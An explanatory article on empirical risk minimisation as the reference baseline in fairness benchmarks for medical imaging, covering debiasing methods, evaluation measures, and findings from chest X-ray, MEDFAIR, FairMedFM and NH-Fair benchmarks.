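# Empirical risk minimisation as the baseline in fairness benchmarks for medical imaging

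## What empirical risk minimisation is and what debiasing methods change

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the ordinary way to train a machine-learning model. It adjusts the model to make the average error over the whole training set as small as possible, ignoring which group each example comes from. A model trained this way on medical images may serve some patients worse than others, so researchers have proposed many debiasing methods, which change the data, the training or the decision thresholds to reduce such differences. A fairness benchmark runs several of these methods on the same images and compares each with ERM. Most debiasing methods have not reliably beaten ERM on medical images. Interpreting the comparison requires knowing exactly what ERM minimises and which part of that quantity each method changes.

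### A chest X-ray classifier and its risk

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, trained classifiers to separate chest X-rays with some abnormality from those with none. They used MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of about 376,000 images from a Boston hospital. Patients aged 18 to 40 make up 14.75% of the data, those aged 40 to 60 make up 32.35%, those aged 60 to 80 make up 39.41%, and those over 80 make up 13.49%. The age groups also differ in health, with 63% of the youngest group's images labelled "No Finding" against 23% of the oldest group's. Classifiers trained with ERM performed much worse on older patients.

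The classifier in *CLARiTy* (2025) did worst on patients under 40, rather than on older patients, in a different collection from the US National Institutes of Health. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, also found weaker performance in the age and sex groups that their datasets under-represent.

An image $x$ has a label $y$ (1 if abnormal, 0 if not), and a network with weights $\theta$ gives it a score $f_\theta(x)$ between 0 and 1. A loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch between score and label. The usual choice for this task is binary cross-entropy, which equals $-\log f_\theta(x)$ for an abnormal image and $-\log(1-f_\theta(x))$ for a normal one. For an abnormal image, the loss is 0.11 if the score is 0.9 and 2.30 if the score is 0.1.

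The risk of a model is its expected loss over the population the patients come from. Nobody can compute this risk, because the population's distribution is unknown. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik describes minimising the empirical risk instead, which is the average loss over the $n$ training examples.

$$\hat R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big),\qquad \hat\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta \hat R(\theta)$$

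If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the probability of error and the empirical risk is the error rate on the training set. Minimising the empirical risk in place of the risk is sound when the training set is large relative to the capacity of the model class, which is roughly the variety of labellings the class can produce. Vapnik points out that with too few examples, even a training error of zero does not guarantee a small probability of error on new cases. A very large dataset can still have too few examples from a small group of patients to provide that guarantee for the group.

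Now sort the training examples by group. If group $g$ has $n_g$ examples and an average loss of $\hat R_g(\theta)$, the empirical risk becomes

$$\hat R(\theta)=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,\hat R_g(\theta).$$

Each group's weight in the total loss is its share of the data, which depends on who had an X-ray at that hospital rather than on a judgement of each group's importance. In the Boston collection, reducing the average loss for patients aged 60 to 80 by a given amount lowers the total almost three times as much as the same reduction for patients over 80.

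Suppose that 90% of patients belong to group A and 10% to group B, and that training can end in one of two models.

| | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 8% | 20% | 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 20 = 9.2% |
| Model 2 | 9% | 14% | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 14 = 9.5% |

Among 1,000 patients, Model 1 makes 92 mistakes and Model 2 makes 95, so ERM selects Model 1, even though Model 2 is six percentage points better for group B and only one point worse for group A. With these error rates, ERM would select Model 2 if group B made up more than a seventh of the data. The example assumes that improving accuracy for group B reduces it for group A, which is often untrue of deep networks on their training data.

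### What each family of methods changes

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022), a benchmark of eleven algorithms on ten medical imaging datasets, sorts debiasing methods by whether they act before, during or after training. The methods can be sorted more finely by which term of the split formula each family replaces.

| Family | Objective or change | Where it uses group labels |
|---|---|---|
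| ERM | minimise $\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\hat R_g(\theta)$ | nowhere |
| Resampling, reweighting | minimise $\sum_g w_g\hat R_g(\theta)$ with chosen weights $w_g$ | training |
| GroupDRO | minimise $\max_g \hat R_g(\theta)$ | training |
| Penalties | minimise $\hat R(\theta)+\lambda D(\theta)$, where $D$ is a difference between groups | training |
| Adversarial removal | minimise $\hat R(\theta)-\lambda A(\theta)$, where $A$ is the loss of a network that predicts the group | training |
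| Separate classifiers | minimise $\hat R_g(\theta_g)$ for each group | training, often prediction |
| Adjusted thresholds | keep $\theta$, call a patient diseased if $f_\theta(x)\ge\tau_g$ | after training, often prediction |
| Weight averaging, data augmentation | minimise $\hat R(\theta)$ with averaged weights or altered images | nowhere |

Resampling and reweighting change ERM the least. The common choice is to weight each group by the inverse of its frequency, so that all groups count equally. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) does this by drawing training examples from each group with equal probability, and Zhang and colleagues call the resulting model Balanced ERM. In the two-group example, the balanced average error is 14% for Model 1 and 11.5% for Model 2, so balancing selects Model 2 instead of ERM's choice, Model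 1.

Equal weights need not produce equal losses, because some groups are harder to fit than others. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) aims to minimise the highest group loss. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for every group. At each step it multiplies each weight by an exponential of the group's current loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and updates the network using the weighted loss. For example, with equal starting weights, losses of 0.08 for group A and 0.20 for group B, and a step size of 1, B's weight is 53% after one step and would be 77% after ten if the losses didn't change. B's weight keeps rising as long as its loss is higher than A's.

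For convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global one, suitable fixed weights give the same solution as minimising the worst-case loss. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and for such losses Sagawa and colleagues construct a counterexample with two data points. Minimising the worst-case loss keeps the larger of the two losses at 0.6, but under every fixed weighting it is 1.0. They also propose a variant that adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant to tune, because small groups tend to show a larger drop from training to test performance.

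Penalty methods minimise the average error plus a penalty $\lambda D$, where $D$ is the difference in error between A and B in percentage points and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose we add a third model that errs on 20% of both groups. The penalised scores are then $9.2+12\lambda$ for Model 1, $9.5+5\lambda$ for Model 2 and 20 for Model 3. When $\lambda$ is zero, the method is ERM and Model 1 has the lowest score. Model 2 has the lowest score when $\lambda$ is between about 0.04 and 2.1. Above 2.1, the lowest score is Model 3's, although Model 3 is no better for B than Model 1 and far worse for A. Depending on the $\lambda$ the experimenter chooses, the same method can therefore reduce the error on B or only increase the error on A.

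Penalties differ mainly in how they measure differences between groups. Of the methods that Zhang and colleagues test, MeanMatch compares the mean score in each group with the mean score over all patients, separately for positive and negative cases, and MMDMatch compares the whole distributions of scores. FairALM treats equality as a constraint and adjusts the strength of the penalty during training. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) penalises the worst-case disparity across several demographic attributes, replacing the maximum with a smooth function to allow gradient-based training.

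Adversarial methods aim to remove information about a protected attribute (age, sex, race or skin type) from a network's internal features or output score. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the attribute from those features or that score. The first network learns to classify the disease while making the adversary's predictions fail. Networks usually encode some demographic information. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) describes a simple classifier trained to predict demographics from the internal features of a chest X-ray network, and reports differences between groups in those features.

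Removing information about a protected attribute has a drawback when the attribute is correlated with the disease. In the data used in *From Detection to Mitigation*, 15.4% of older patients had an enlarged heart, against 10.3% of younger ones. A score that carried no information about age could not reflect this difference. The adversarial method in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues therefore uses a weaker requirement, that the score carry no information about the group once the true label is known. Older patients can still score higher on average because more of them are ill. The related disentanglement methods in *MEDFAIR* are designed to encode the diagnosis and the protected attribute in separate parts of the internal representation.

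Separate classifiers replace the single set of weights $\theta$ with weights specific to each group. The motive appears in the original theory, where Vapnik remarked that a class of functions may contain no predictor that is good for all inputs but still contain good ones for particular regions. Zhang and colleagues train one full model per group. Zong and colleagues include a version that shares most of the network and separates only the final classification layer. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) joins several group-specific models through a gating mechanism. Full separation leaves each model with less training data. For example, a model for the over-80s in the Boston collection would learn from only 13.49% of the images.

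Adjusting thresholds after training keeps the network the same and changes only the cut-off, so a score of 0.4 might count as disease in one group and not in another. The model still ranks patients within a group in the same order, but the balance between missed disease and false alarms changes.

The last row of the table lists methods that were not designed for fairness. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) developed one of them, stochastic weight averaging densely (*SWAD*), to produce models that keep working on data from a new source. It averages the network's weights from every training iteration between the point where the validation loss stops falling and the point where it clearly rises. The average tends to lie in the middle of a flat region of the loss surface, where small changes in the weights change the loss very little. If new patients shift that surface somewhat, the loss rises less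 for a model in a flat region than for one in a narrow minimum. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* objects that such methods may favour majority groups, since no term in the objective refers to the minority.

Data augmentation alters the training images at random, for example by rotating or cropping them, and keeps the labels. Whether it counts as part of ERM or as a separate method is partly a matter of convention. The ERM baseline of Zong and colleagues includes random crops, flips and rotations of up to 15 degrees. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, list a stronger recipe, RandAugment, as a method to compare with ERM. Both approaches minimise an average loss without taking groups into account, so readers need to know which augmentations the ERM model used when a method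 is reported to beat it.

### How benchmarks score a model

The most common measure in these benchmarks is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model scores a random diseased patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect ranking. It does not depend on a decision threshold, so using a different threshold for each group leaves every group's AUC unchanged.

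Worst-group performance is the score of the group for which the model does worst, and the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group scores. The lower-resolution version of the classifier in *CLARiTy* had an AUC of 0.749 for patients under 40, 0.805 for those aged 40 to 59, 0.795 for those aged 60 to 74 and 0.798 for those aged 75 and over. Its worst-group AUC is therefore 0.749 and its gap is 0.056. The oldest group has only 550 images, so its AUC is a rough estimate.

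The AUC over all patients in that test was 0.808, higher than in any of the four age bands, so it cannot be an average of them. Unlike risk, AUC is not a weighted sum of its values in each group, because the overall figure also compares diseased patients of one age with healthy patients of another. Those pairs are often easier to rank when disease is more common at some ages. The methods in the table also train on a loss rather than on AUC itself, in the hope that reducing the loss will raise AUC.

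A clinic needs a threshold to act on a score. At a given threshold, sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag. Equalised odds holds when sensitivity and specificity each have the same value in every group.

Suppose a threshold flags 80 of 100 diseased and 10 of 100 healthy younger patients, and 90 of 100 diseased and 25 of 100 healthy older patients. Sensitivity is then 80% for younger patients and 90% for older ones, and specificity is 90% and 75%, respectively. Zong and colleagues combine such differences into a single score, one minus their average, where 1 means perfect equality. The score here is 0.875. It does not show which group is worse off. Older patients have fewer missed diagnoses but more false alarms, so the answer depends on the relative harm of the two errors.

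A model is calibrated for a group if each score matches the frequency of disease among the group's patients who receive it, so that 30% of those who score 0.3 have the disease. Benchmarks usually report the expected calibration error, the average distance between scores and observed frequencies, where lower is better. Zhang and colleagues recount the known result that when disease is more common in one group than in another, no imperfect classifier can be calibrated in both and also satisfy equalised odds on its scores. Rates of "No Finding" in their age groups range from 23% to 63%, so we should expect a method that equalises error rates across these groups to worsen calibration in at least one of them.

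### Three aims that a method can have

Group parity is the aim of making a performance measure equal across groups. Zong and colleagues think it fits the allocation of scarce resources, such as intensive care beds, where one group's gain is another's loss. If parity is the only aim, a model can meet it by levelling down, which means making the better-served group worse off without helping anyone. Model 3, for example, has perfect parity with 20% errors in both groups.

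Max-min fairness means maximising worst-group performance. Model 2 ranks first by this measure, with a 14% error rate in its worst group against 20% for the other two, and harming the better-served group does not improve a model's ranking. Zong and colleagues consider max-min fairness the better aim for diagnosis, though it allows a wider gap between groups if the worst-served group gains at all.

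Fairness without harm means reducing the gap while leaving no group worse off than under ERM. Tan and colleagues express the second requirement as a condition that each group's risk be no higher than under the ERM model. Model 2 fails this condition because group A's error rises from 8% to 9%.

Tan and colleagues compare each candidate with the ERM model and place it in one of four zones: both groups gain, the disadvantaged group gains at the other's expense, both lose, or the advantaged group gains while the disadvantaged one loses. They look for a model in the first zone, then the second, then the third, moving on only if a zone is empty. Because the zones are defined relative to the ERM model, training it poorly makes the first zone easy to reach.

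This third aim is also hard to reconcile with the formula. A model with 8% errors in A and 14% in B, for example, would harm neither group and help B compared with Model 1. But its overall error would be 8.6%, below Model 1's 9.2%, so ERM would already have picked it. In general, when models are compared by their training loss on the training data, no model of the same class can do better than a true minimiser for one group without doing worse for another. A method that achieves fairness without harm must therefore gain its advantage in some other way. It may generalise better to new patients, use a richer class of models, or improve a measure such as AUC that the loss only approximates. Alternatively, the ERM run it is compared with may have stopped well short of the minimum.

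## How ERM became the reference that fairness methods must beat

Published comparisons have often used a poorly trained ERM model, which is easy to beat. ERM became a harder reference to beat once researchers trained it more carefully and found that most methods designed to improve on it did not outperform it.

ERM has been a point of comparison for as long as the principle has existed. In the 1991 paper that introduced ERM to many machine-learning researchers, Vapnik reports that a neural network trained this way misclassified 5.1% of digits from US mail. Methods that also limited the network's capacity reduced the error to about 4%, and one that fitted a separate predictor to each region of the input reached 3.3%. Vapnik counted weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, among the ways of limiting capacity that go beyond ERM. Benchmarks such as that of Tan and colleagues now tune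 weight decay as part of ERM, so the term covers more than it did in 1991.

### The domain generalisation benchmark of 2020

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) set the pattern for later benchmarks, although its subject was domain generalisation rather than fairness. Domain generalisation means training a model on data from several sources, or domains, and predicting on a source it has never seen, such as a new hospital. The paper reviewed a hundred articles from a decade of this research. The articles used different datasets, network architectures and model selection rules, so nobody could tell whether a better result came from the method. Some did not report how hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) were chosen, so the choice may have relied on the test data.

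Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore built a common testbed, DomainBed, with seven image datasets, ERM and eight alternative algorithms. They held out one domain at a time for testing, trained on the others, and tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and test domain. They repeated the whole study three times with fresh random choices, which required training 45,900 networks.

They also applied three selection rules to the same runs. One picks the model with the best accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. Another leaves out each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on the omitted domain. The third, the oracle, uses images from the test domain, so they do not accept it as a valid benchmarking method. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent for ERM and five of the alternatives.

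| Algorithm | Training-domain selection | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL (matches mean and covariance of features across domains) | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Mixup (trains on blends of images from different domains) | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MMD (matches whole feature distributions) | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| IRM (seeks features for which one classifier is optimal in all domains) | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
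| GroupDRO (with domains as groups) | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection rule. Changing the rule moved ERM's own average by up to 5.1 points, so a paper that used one rule for its own method and another for the baseline could have reported a large gain even if its method was no better than ERM. Rerunning the baseline can also change its score by more than a method's lead. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) later reported 66.6 for ERM on the same seven datasets, a shift of 0.4 points, which is twice CORAL's lead in the first column.

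The new ERM runs also beat the best published results on all four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them, for example by 67.5% to 65.5% on Office-Home. They suspect that ERM did better because of a larger network, strong data augmentation, careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. The older methods might have gained from the same changes, so this result shows that earlier comparisons were weak but not that ERM is the better method. The table gives stronger evidence because it compares all methods under equal conditions.

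With oracle selection, IRM scored 70.2% on Colored MNIST and ERM 58.5%. In this dataset, the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label during training, but the relationship changes in the test domain. ERM was ahead on the other six datasets, averaging 70.7% to IRM's 69.0%. The method in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* later reached 65.4% on Colored MNIST, against 52.7% for ERM. Similar averages across datasets can therefore hide a real advantage on data with a strong misleading cue.

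### Data balancing and worst-group accuracy

The next comparison, *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), also co-written by Lopez-Paz, examined misleading cues of this kind in two image and two text datasets. It defines a group as a combination of a class and an attribute, such as blond men. In its celebrity photographs, 24.2% of women but 2.0% of men are blond. A model trained to recognise blond hair can therefore gain overall accuracy by relying on sex, while doing worse on blond men, who appear in 1,387 of 162,770 images.

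They compared ERM and two specialised methods with four ways of balancing the data. The specialised methods were GroupDRO and Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains briefly with ERM, finds the examples the model gets wrong, and trains again with those examples repeated. They ran each method five times at each of 50 random hyperparameter settings and kept the setting with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. The last column below leaves out MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs.

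| Method | Group labels in training | Worst-group accuracy, four datasets | Without MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 73.5 | 75.5 |
| JTT | no | 74.1 | 76.3 |
| Subsampling by class | no | 69.6 | 71.2 |
| Reweighting by class | no | 76.2 | 78.8 |
| Reweighting by group | yes | 78.4 | 81.3 |
| Subsampling by group | yes | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| GroupDRO | yes | 80.5 | 81.3 |

GroupDRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, discarding data until all groups were the same size did slightly better than GroupDRO. For the bird photographs, this left only 224 of 4,795 images for training, yet it gave the highest worst-group accuracy of any method.

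Group balancing beat plain ERM by about five points in this study. The results show that a specialised method can beat plain ERM by a wide margin and still improve little on balancing. Balanced ERM is therefore the harder and more informative reference for methods that use group labels in training.

### Penalties and worst-group methods on hospital records

In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) at Stanford tested fairness methods on tabular clinical data, meaning records of diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results. They examined 25 combinations of database, outcome and protected attribute. For each combination, they trained an ordinary model and then added one of six fairness penalties, at ten strengths $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 10.

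The penalties usually reduced the differences they targeted, but performance within groups got worse almost everywhere. In one case, a penalty on differences between age groups reduced a measure of divergence between their risk scores from 0.041 to 0.001, but AUC fell sharply in every age group. In another, the strongest penalty on differences between the sexes increased the disparity it was meant to reduce, from 0.0056 to 0.0069. The design somewhat favoured the baseline, because 50 network configurations were searched for the unpenalised model and the best one was reused for all the penalised models.

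A second study examined max-min fairness instead of parity. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared ERM on all patients with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, selection by worst-group performance and five versions of GroupDRO, using five prediction tasks from three databases. To compare a method with ERM, they resampled the test patients 1,000 times, computed the difference between the two models each time, and took the range containing the middle 95% of the differences.

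With few exceptions, no approach improved on ERM overall, for the worst-off group or for any other group. One exception was balanced sampling, which lowered the calibration error for Black patients from 0.0065 to 0.0030 when predicting death in hospital. The study may have missed modest gains because estimates for small groups were imprecise. For example, ERM's AUC on that task for patients aged 18 to 30 was 0.73, with an interval from 0.64 to 0.80.

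### How the protocols reached medical imaging

Haoran Zhang, Stephen Pfohl and Marzyeh Ghassemi, who had worked on the 2021 study of hospital records, carried these protocols into medical imaging in the chest X-ray benchmark of Zhang and colleagues. They took the MMDMatch and MeanMatch penalties from Pfohl's work and again resampled the test set to estimate how much each method differed from a baseline. They chose Balanced ERM as the baseline, citing its strong worst-group performance in experiments by Idrissi and colleagues.

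Zhang and Ghassemi also contributed to a broader benchmark, *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, three of them chest X-ray collections. Explicitly following Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed, the team ran a random hyperparameter search of 16 trials for every algorithm, including ERM. They then retrained each algorithm at its best setting with three random seeds.

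Zong and colleagues designed *MEDFAIR* similarly, with ERM as the baseline and three selection rules. Their criticism of earlier fairness research closely matches the one made of domain generalisation. Studies differed in datasets, backbones (the main network that processes the image), selection rules and fairness measures, and some did not specify a selection rule. Many had tested only small models on tabular data. Tan and colleagues add that papers often used one fixed set of hyperparameters for all methods and datasets, or compared a new method with an undertrained baseline.

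### Why ERM suits the role

ERM is also a suitable baseline for a mathematical reason: many debiasing methods contain it as a special case. Penalty methods, for example, reduce to ERM when $\lambda=0$. The penalty methods of Zhang and colleagues also sample equally from every group, so without the penalty they become Balanced ERM. GroupDRO also becomes Balanced ERM if its step size is zero, because the group weights then stay at their equal starting values. Comparing any of these methods only with plain ERM would mix the effect of the penalty or the changing weights with the effect of balancing.

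Because setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ERM, a search that includes zero cannot select a model that scores below the matching ERM run on the validation measure used to choose the model. If a method does clearly worse than ERM on test data, either the search left out zero or the method's validation advantage did not carry over. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) uses ERM as a constraint, minimising the penalty only among models that already minimise the average loss. This approach is motivated by a suspicion that ordinary penalties raise the average loss enough to hurt performance on both familiar and new data.

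ERM is also roughly what a hospital or vendor would deploy if no fairness method existed. Tan and colleagues observe that practitioners rarely try many fairness algorithms and instead tune the model they already have. Practitioners therefore need to know whether a debiasing method is worth adopting in place of that tuned model.

ERM also needs no group labels for training, which is an advantage because such labels are often missing. One of the databases in the 2020 study by Pfohl and colleagues covered more than eight million patients but had no data on race or ethnicity. Group labels are still needed to select a model by its worst-group accuracy and to evaluate its fairness. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points. Fairness benchmarks have often used group labels to select the ERM baseline,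 which a hospital without those labels could not do.

Finally, ERM gives "harm" a definite meaning. Tan and colleagues write the no-harm condition for a candidate model $h$ as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid A=a\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h_{\text{erm}}(X),Y)\mid A=a\big]\quad\text{for every group } a,$$

where $X$ is the image, $Y$ the true label, $A$ the patient's group and $h_{\text{erm}}$ the ERM model.

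In practice there is no single $h_{\text{erm}}$, because ERM runs with different settings perform differently across groups. Tan and colleagues find the best score any run achieves for each group, then pick the run whose group scores are closest to those best scores. This choice can determine whether a new method appears to harm a group. For example, a method with error rates of 9% in group A and 19% in group B harms neither group compared with an ERM model at 10% and 22%, but it harms group A compared with a better-tuned one at 8% and 20%.

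### The objection that ERM is not neutral

Treating ERM as the default can hide the choices it makes. It weights groups by their share of the data. It also assumes that new patients come from the same distribution as the training data, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out nobody can test in advance. And it learns the errors in its labels. Software extracts the labels for the Boston X-rays from radiologists' reports, and Zhang and colleagues cite an evaluation in which its "No Finding" labels reached an F1 score of only 54.3%, where 100% would mean perfect agreement with radiologists.

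When label errors differ between groups, a model that is better for the patients the no-harm criterion should protect can be classed as harmful. Suppose 30% of group B have a disease but only 20% of the group are labelled as having it, and the images carry no further information, so the best a model can do is give everyone in the group the same score. ERM learns a score of 0.2. On the recorded labels, its cross-entropy loss is 0.500, while a model that gives the correct score of 0.3 has a loss of 0.526 and so counts as harmful. On the true diagnoses, ERM has the higher loss, at 0.639 compared with 0.611 for the other model.

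The usual reply is that a reference does not have to be ideal. A drug trial may compare a new treatment with standard care, even if that care is flawed, because it is what patients would otherwise receive. Pfohl and colleagues (2021) similarly caution that their results do not show that ERM is sufficient for equitable models, only that the alternatives they tested are unlikely to do better.

This reply deals well with the weighting of groups, since a benchmark can report Balanced ERM alongside ERM and show readers how much the results depend on group size. It does not deal with biased labels. In the example, the correct model would score worse than any model that reproduces the recorded 20%, however that model was trained, and only more accurate test labels would change the result.

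## What the benchmarks found on medical images

Four large benchmarks have compared debiasing methods with ERM on medical images. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues published a benchmark on chest X-rays, and Zong and colleagues published the broader *MEDFAIR*. *FairMedFM*, by Jin, Xu and colleagues (2024), tested foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on broad data and then adapted to a task. In February 2026, Tan and colleagues released NH-Fair, which tests for fairness without harm. None of the four found a method that consistently beats its baseline, but they tested very different ranges of methods and images.

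| Benchmark | Methods besides ERM | Medical datasets used to compare them | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 9, including Balanced ERM | 2 | DenseNet-121 |
| Zong and colleagues | 10 | 10 | ResNet-18 |
| Jin and colleagues | 3 for classification, 3 for segmentation | 3 for classification, 1 for segmentation | Foundation models |
| Tan and colleagues | 13 | 2, plus 5 non-medical | ResNet-18 |

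### Chest X-rays and the balanced baseline

Zhang and colleagues used MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, a similar collection from Stanford. They trained separate classifiers for a collapsed lung, a fracture and "No Finding", and compared results by patients' age, sex, and race or ethnicity. Every classifier was a DenseNet-121, a standard 121-layer image network, pre-trained on everyday photographs. They held out a sixth of each dataset for testing and divided the rest into five parts. For each hyperparameter setting, they trained five models, each time using a different part for validation, and kept the setting with the highest average worst-group AUC.

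Four of the methods aim at equalised odds: the adversarial method, MMDMatch, MeanMatch and FairALM. Another three, GroupDRO, JTT and adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), are meant to help the patients for whom a model performs worst. In ARL, a second network learns to put more weight on examples with a high loss. ARL and JTT do not use group labels in training.

No method was significantly better than Balanced ERM on any measure, judging by 95% intervals from 250 resamplings of the test set. GroupDRO did not significantly improve worst-group performance. JTT and ARL tended to produce weaker and less well-calibrated models. The methods that aim for equalised odds achieved it only with strong penalties, which worsened performance in every group.

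Balancing is a debiasing method, and in some cases it beat both plain ERM and separate models for each group, especially on AUC. So the study supports the conclusion that more elaborate methods add nothing measurable once the groups are balanced, but not the broader claim that nothing beats ERM.

The results also depend on the measure. Under ERM, neither AUC nor calibration error differed significantly between Black and White patients. At a fixed threshold, however, the model misclassified sick Black patients as healthy more often than sick White patients, and correctly classified healthy Black patients more often than healthy White patients.

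Zhang and colleagues say their results for "No Finding" in MIMIC-CXR are representative of their other tasks. That label is unreliable, since a radiologist who checked a sample of the reports often disagreed with it. The study also covers only one kind of image and one network architecture, and it leaves out methods that adjust a model after training.

### Ten datasets and a test in new hospitals

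*MEDFAIR* extended the comparison to many more kinds of image. Its ten datasets contain chest X-rays, photographs of skin and of the retina, CT scans of the heart and lungs, three-dimensional retinal scans and brain MRI, and range in size from 110 scans to 370,955 images. Zong and colleagues trained over 7,000 models and compared patients by age, sex, race or skin type, one attribute at a time. They used ResNet-18, a fairly small network, partly to avoid overfitting the smaller datasets, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

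The ten alternatives to ERM were resampling, separate final classifiers for each group, GroupDRO, three adversarial methods, two disentanglement methods, and two methods that look for flat regions of the loss surface, SWAD and sharpness-aware minimisation. Both later benchmarks also include one of the adversarial methods, LAFTR (Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations).

ERM had a clear gap in AUC between groups on most combinations of dataset and attribute, so the other methods had room to improve on it. Zong and colleagues ranked all eleven algorithms on each combination and averaged the ranks. No algorithm ranked significantly above ERM on worst-group AUC, the AUC gap or overall AUC. The rank test was sensitive enough to find significant differences between some of the algorithms, but ERM was always in the leading set.

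Tests under distribution shift used two pairs of datasets. One pair was CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, which come from different hospitals, and the other was two sets of brain scans from MRI machines of different field strengths. In each test, the model chosen on one dataset was applied directly to the other. Again, no method was significantly better than ERM. Some methods that had ranked above ERM on data from the same distribution ranked below it on the new data, so a small advantage in the first kind of test may not hold at another hospital.

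SWAD ranked first for both worst-group and overall AUC, in the same-distribution tests and in the shifted ones. Zong and colleagues call it promising but stress that its lead over ERM was not significant. They note that methods like SWAD tend to improve performance for every group but can widen the gap between groups when the better-served group gains more. SWAD therefore looks better when judged by max-min fairness than by parity.

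The researchers attribute the other methods' weak results to the fact that each one targets a particular source of bias. Resampling, for example, deals with groups of unequal size, and disentanglement deals with misleading correlations. A real dataset usually has several problems at once, including wrong labels and groups in which disease is harder to see. SWAD makes no assumption about the source of bias, which may be why it did well across the datasets. The benchmark did not test this explanation directly, because the sources of bias in real patient data are hard to isolate.

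The absence of a significant winner is also weaker evidence than the number of trained models might suggest. Nine of the 20 combinations of dataset and attribute come from datasets with 550 images or fewer. A test set made from a fifth of the smallest dataset would contain 22 scans. A group's AUC on so few patients is mostly noise, yet a ranking on that dataset counts as much as one on hundreds of thousands of X-rays. The benchmark could easily have missed a modest real advantage for SWAD, and none of the later benchmarks described here included SWAD in its main comparison of debiasing methods.

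### Debiasing foundation models

A hospital that adapts a foundation model trains far fewer weights than one that trains a whole network, so earlier results might not apply. *FairMedFM* evaluates 20 foundation models on 17 datasets. Eleven classify images, and nine perform segmentation, which means outlining an organ or lesion. Performance differences between groups were common in both tasks. Across the classification experiments, the AUC gap between the sexes averaged more than five percentage points.

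The test of debiasing was much smaller than these totals suggest. For classification, Jin and colleagues combined three debiasing methods with two ways of adapting a model. Linear probing keeps the pre-trained network fixed and trains only a final classifier on its features. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) also trains small matrices added inside the network, so the features can change. The AUC values below are percentages, averaged over MIMIC-CXR, the skin-lesion collection HAM10000 and the eye-image set FairVLMed10k.

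| Training | AUC, women | AUC, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 75.51 | 76.04 | 0.53 |
| Linear probing + GroupDRO | 75.15 | 75.68 | 0.54 |
| Linear probing + resampling | 76.01 | 75.45 | 0.56 |
| Linear probing + LAFTR | 76.15 | 75.69 | 0.46 |
| LoRA | 83.25 | 81.30 | 1.95 |
| LoRA + GroupDRO | 79.95 | 78.73 | 1.22 |
| LoRA + resampling | 84.32 | 82.46 | 1.86 |
| LoRA + LAFTR | 80.08 | 80.70 | 0.62 |

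With linear probing, debiasing barely changed the results. With LoRA, LAFTR reduced the gap between the sexes by about two thirds, but it did so by levelling down, as AUC fell by 3.2 points for women and 0.6 for men. GroupDRO also narrowed the gap while lowering AUC for both sexes. Resampling raised AUC by about one point for each sex and left the gap almost unchanged. The largest improvement in AUC came from replacing linear probing with LoRA without any debiasing, which added 7.7 points for women and 5.3 for men but widened the gap.

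The gaps in this table probably understate the differences between women and men within each dataset. They match the difference between the average for women and the average for men, so opposite differences in separate datasets can cancel out. If women were ahead by four points in one dataset and men by four in another, the gap in the table would be zero. Jin and colleagues report that their models generally did better on women in MIMIC-CXR and on men in FairVLMed10k, so some cancellation is likely. The AUC for each sex is more reliable here than the gap, although it too is an average over three quite different tasks.

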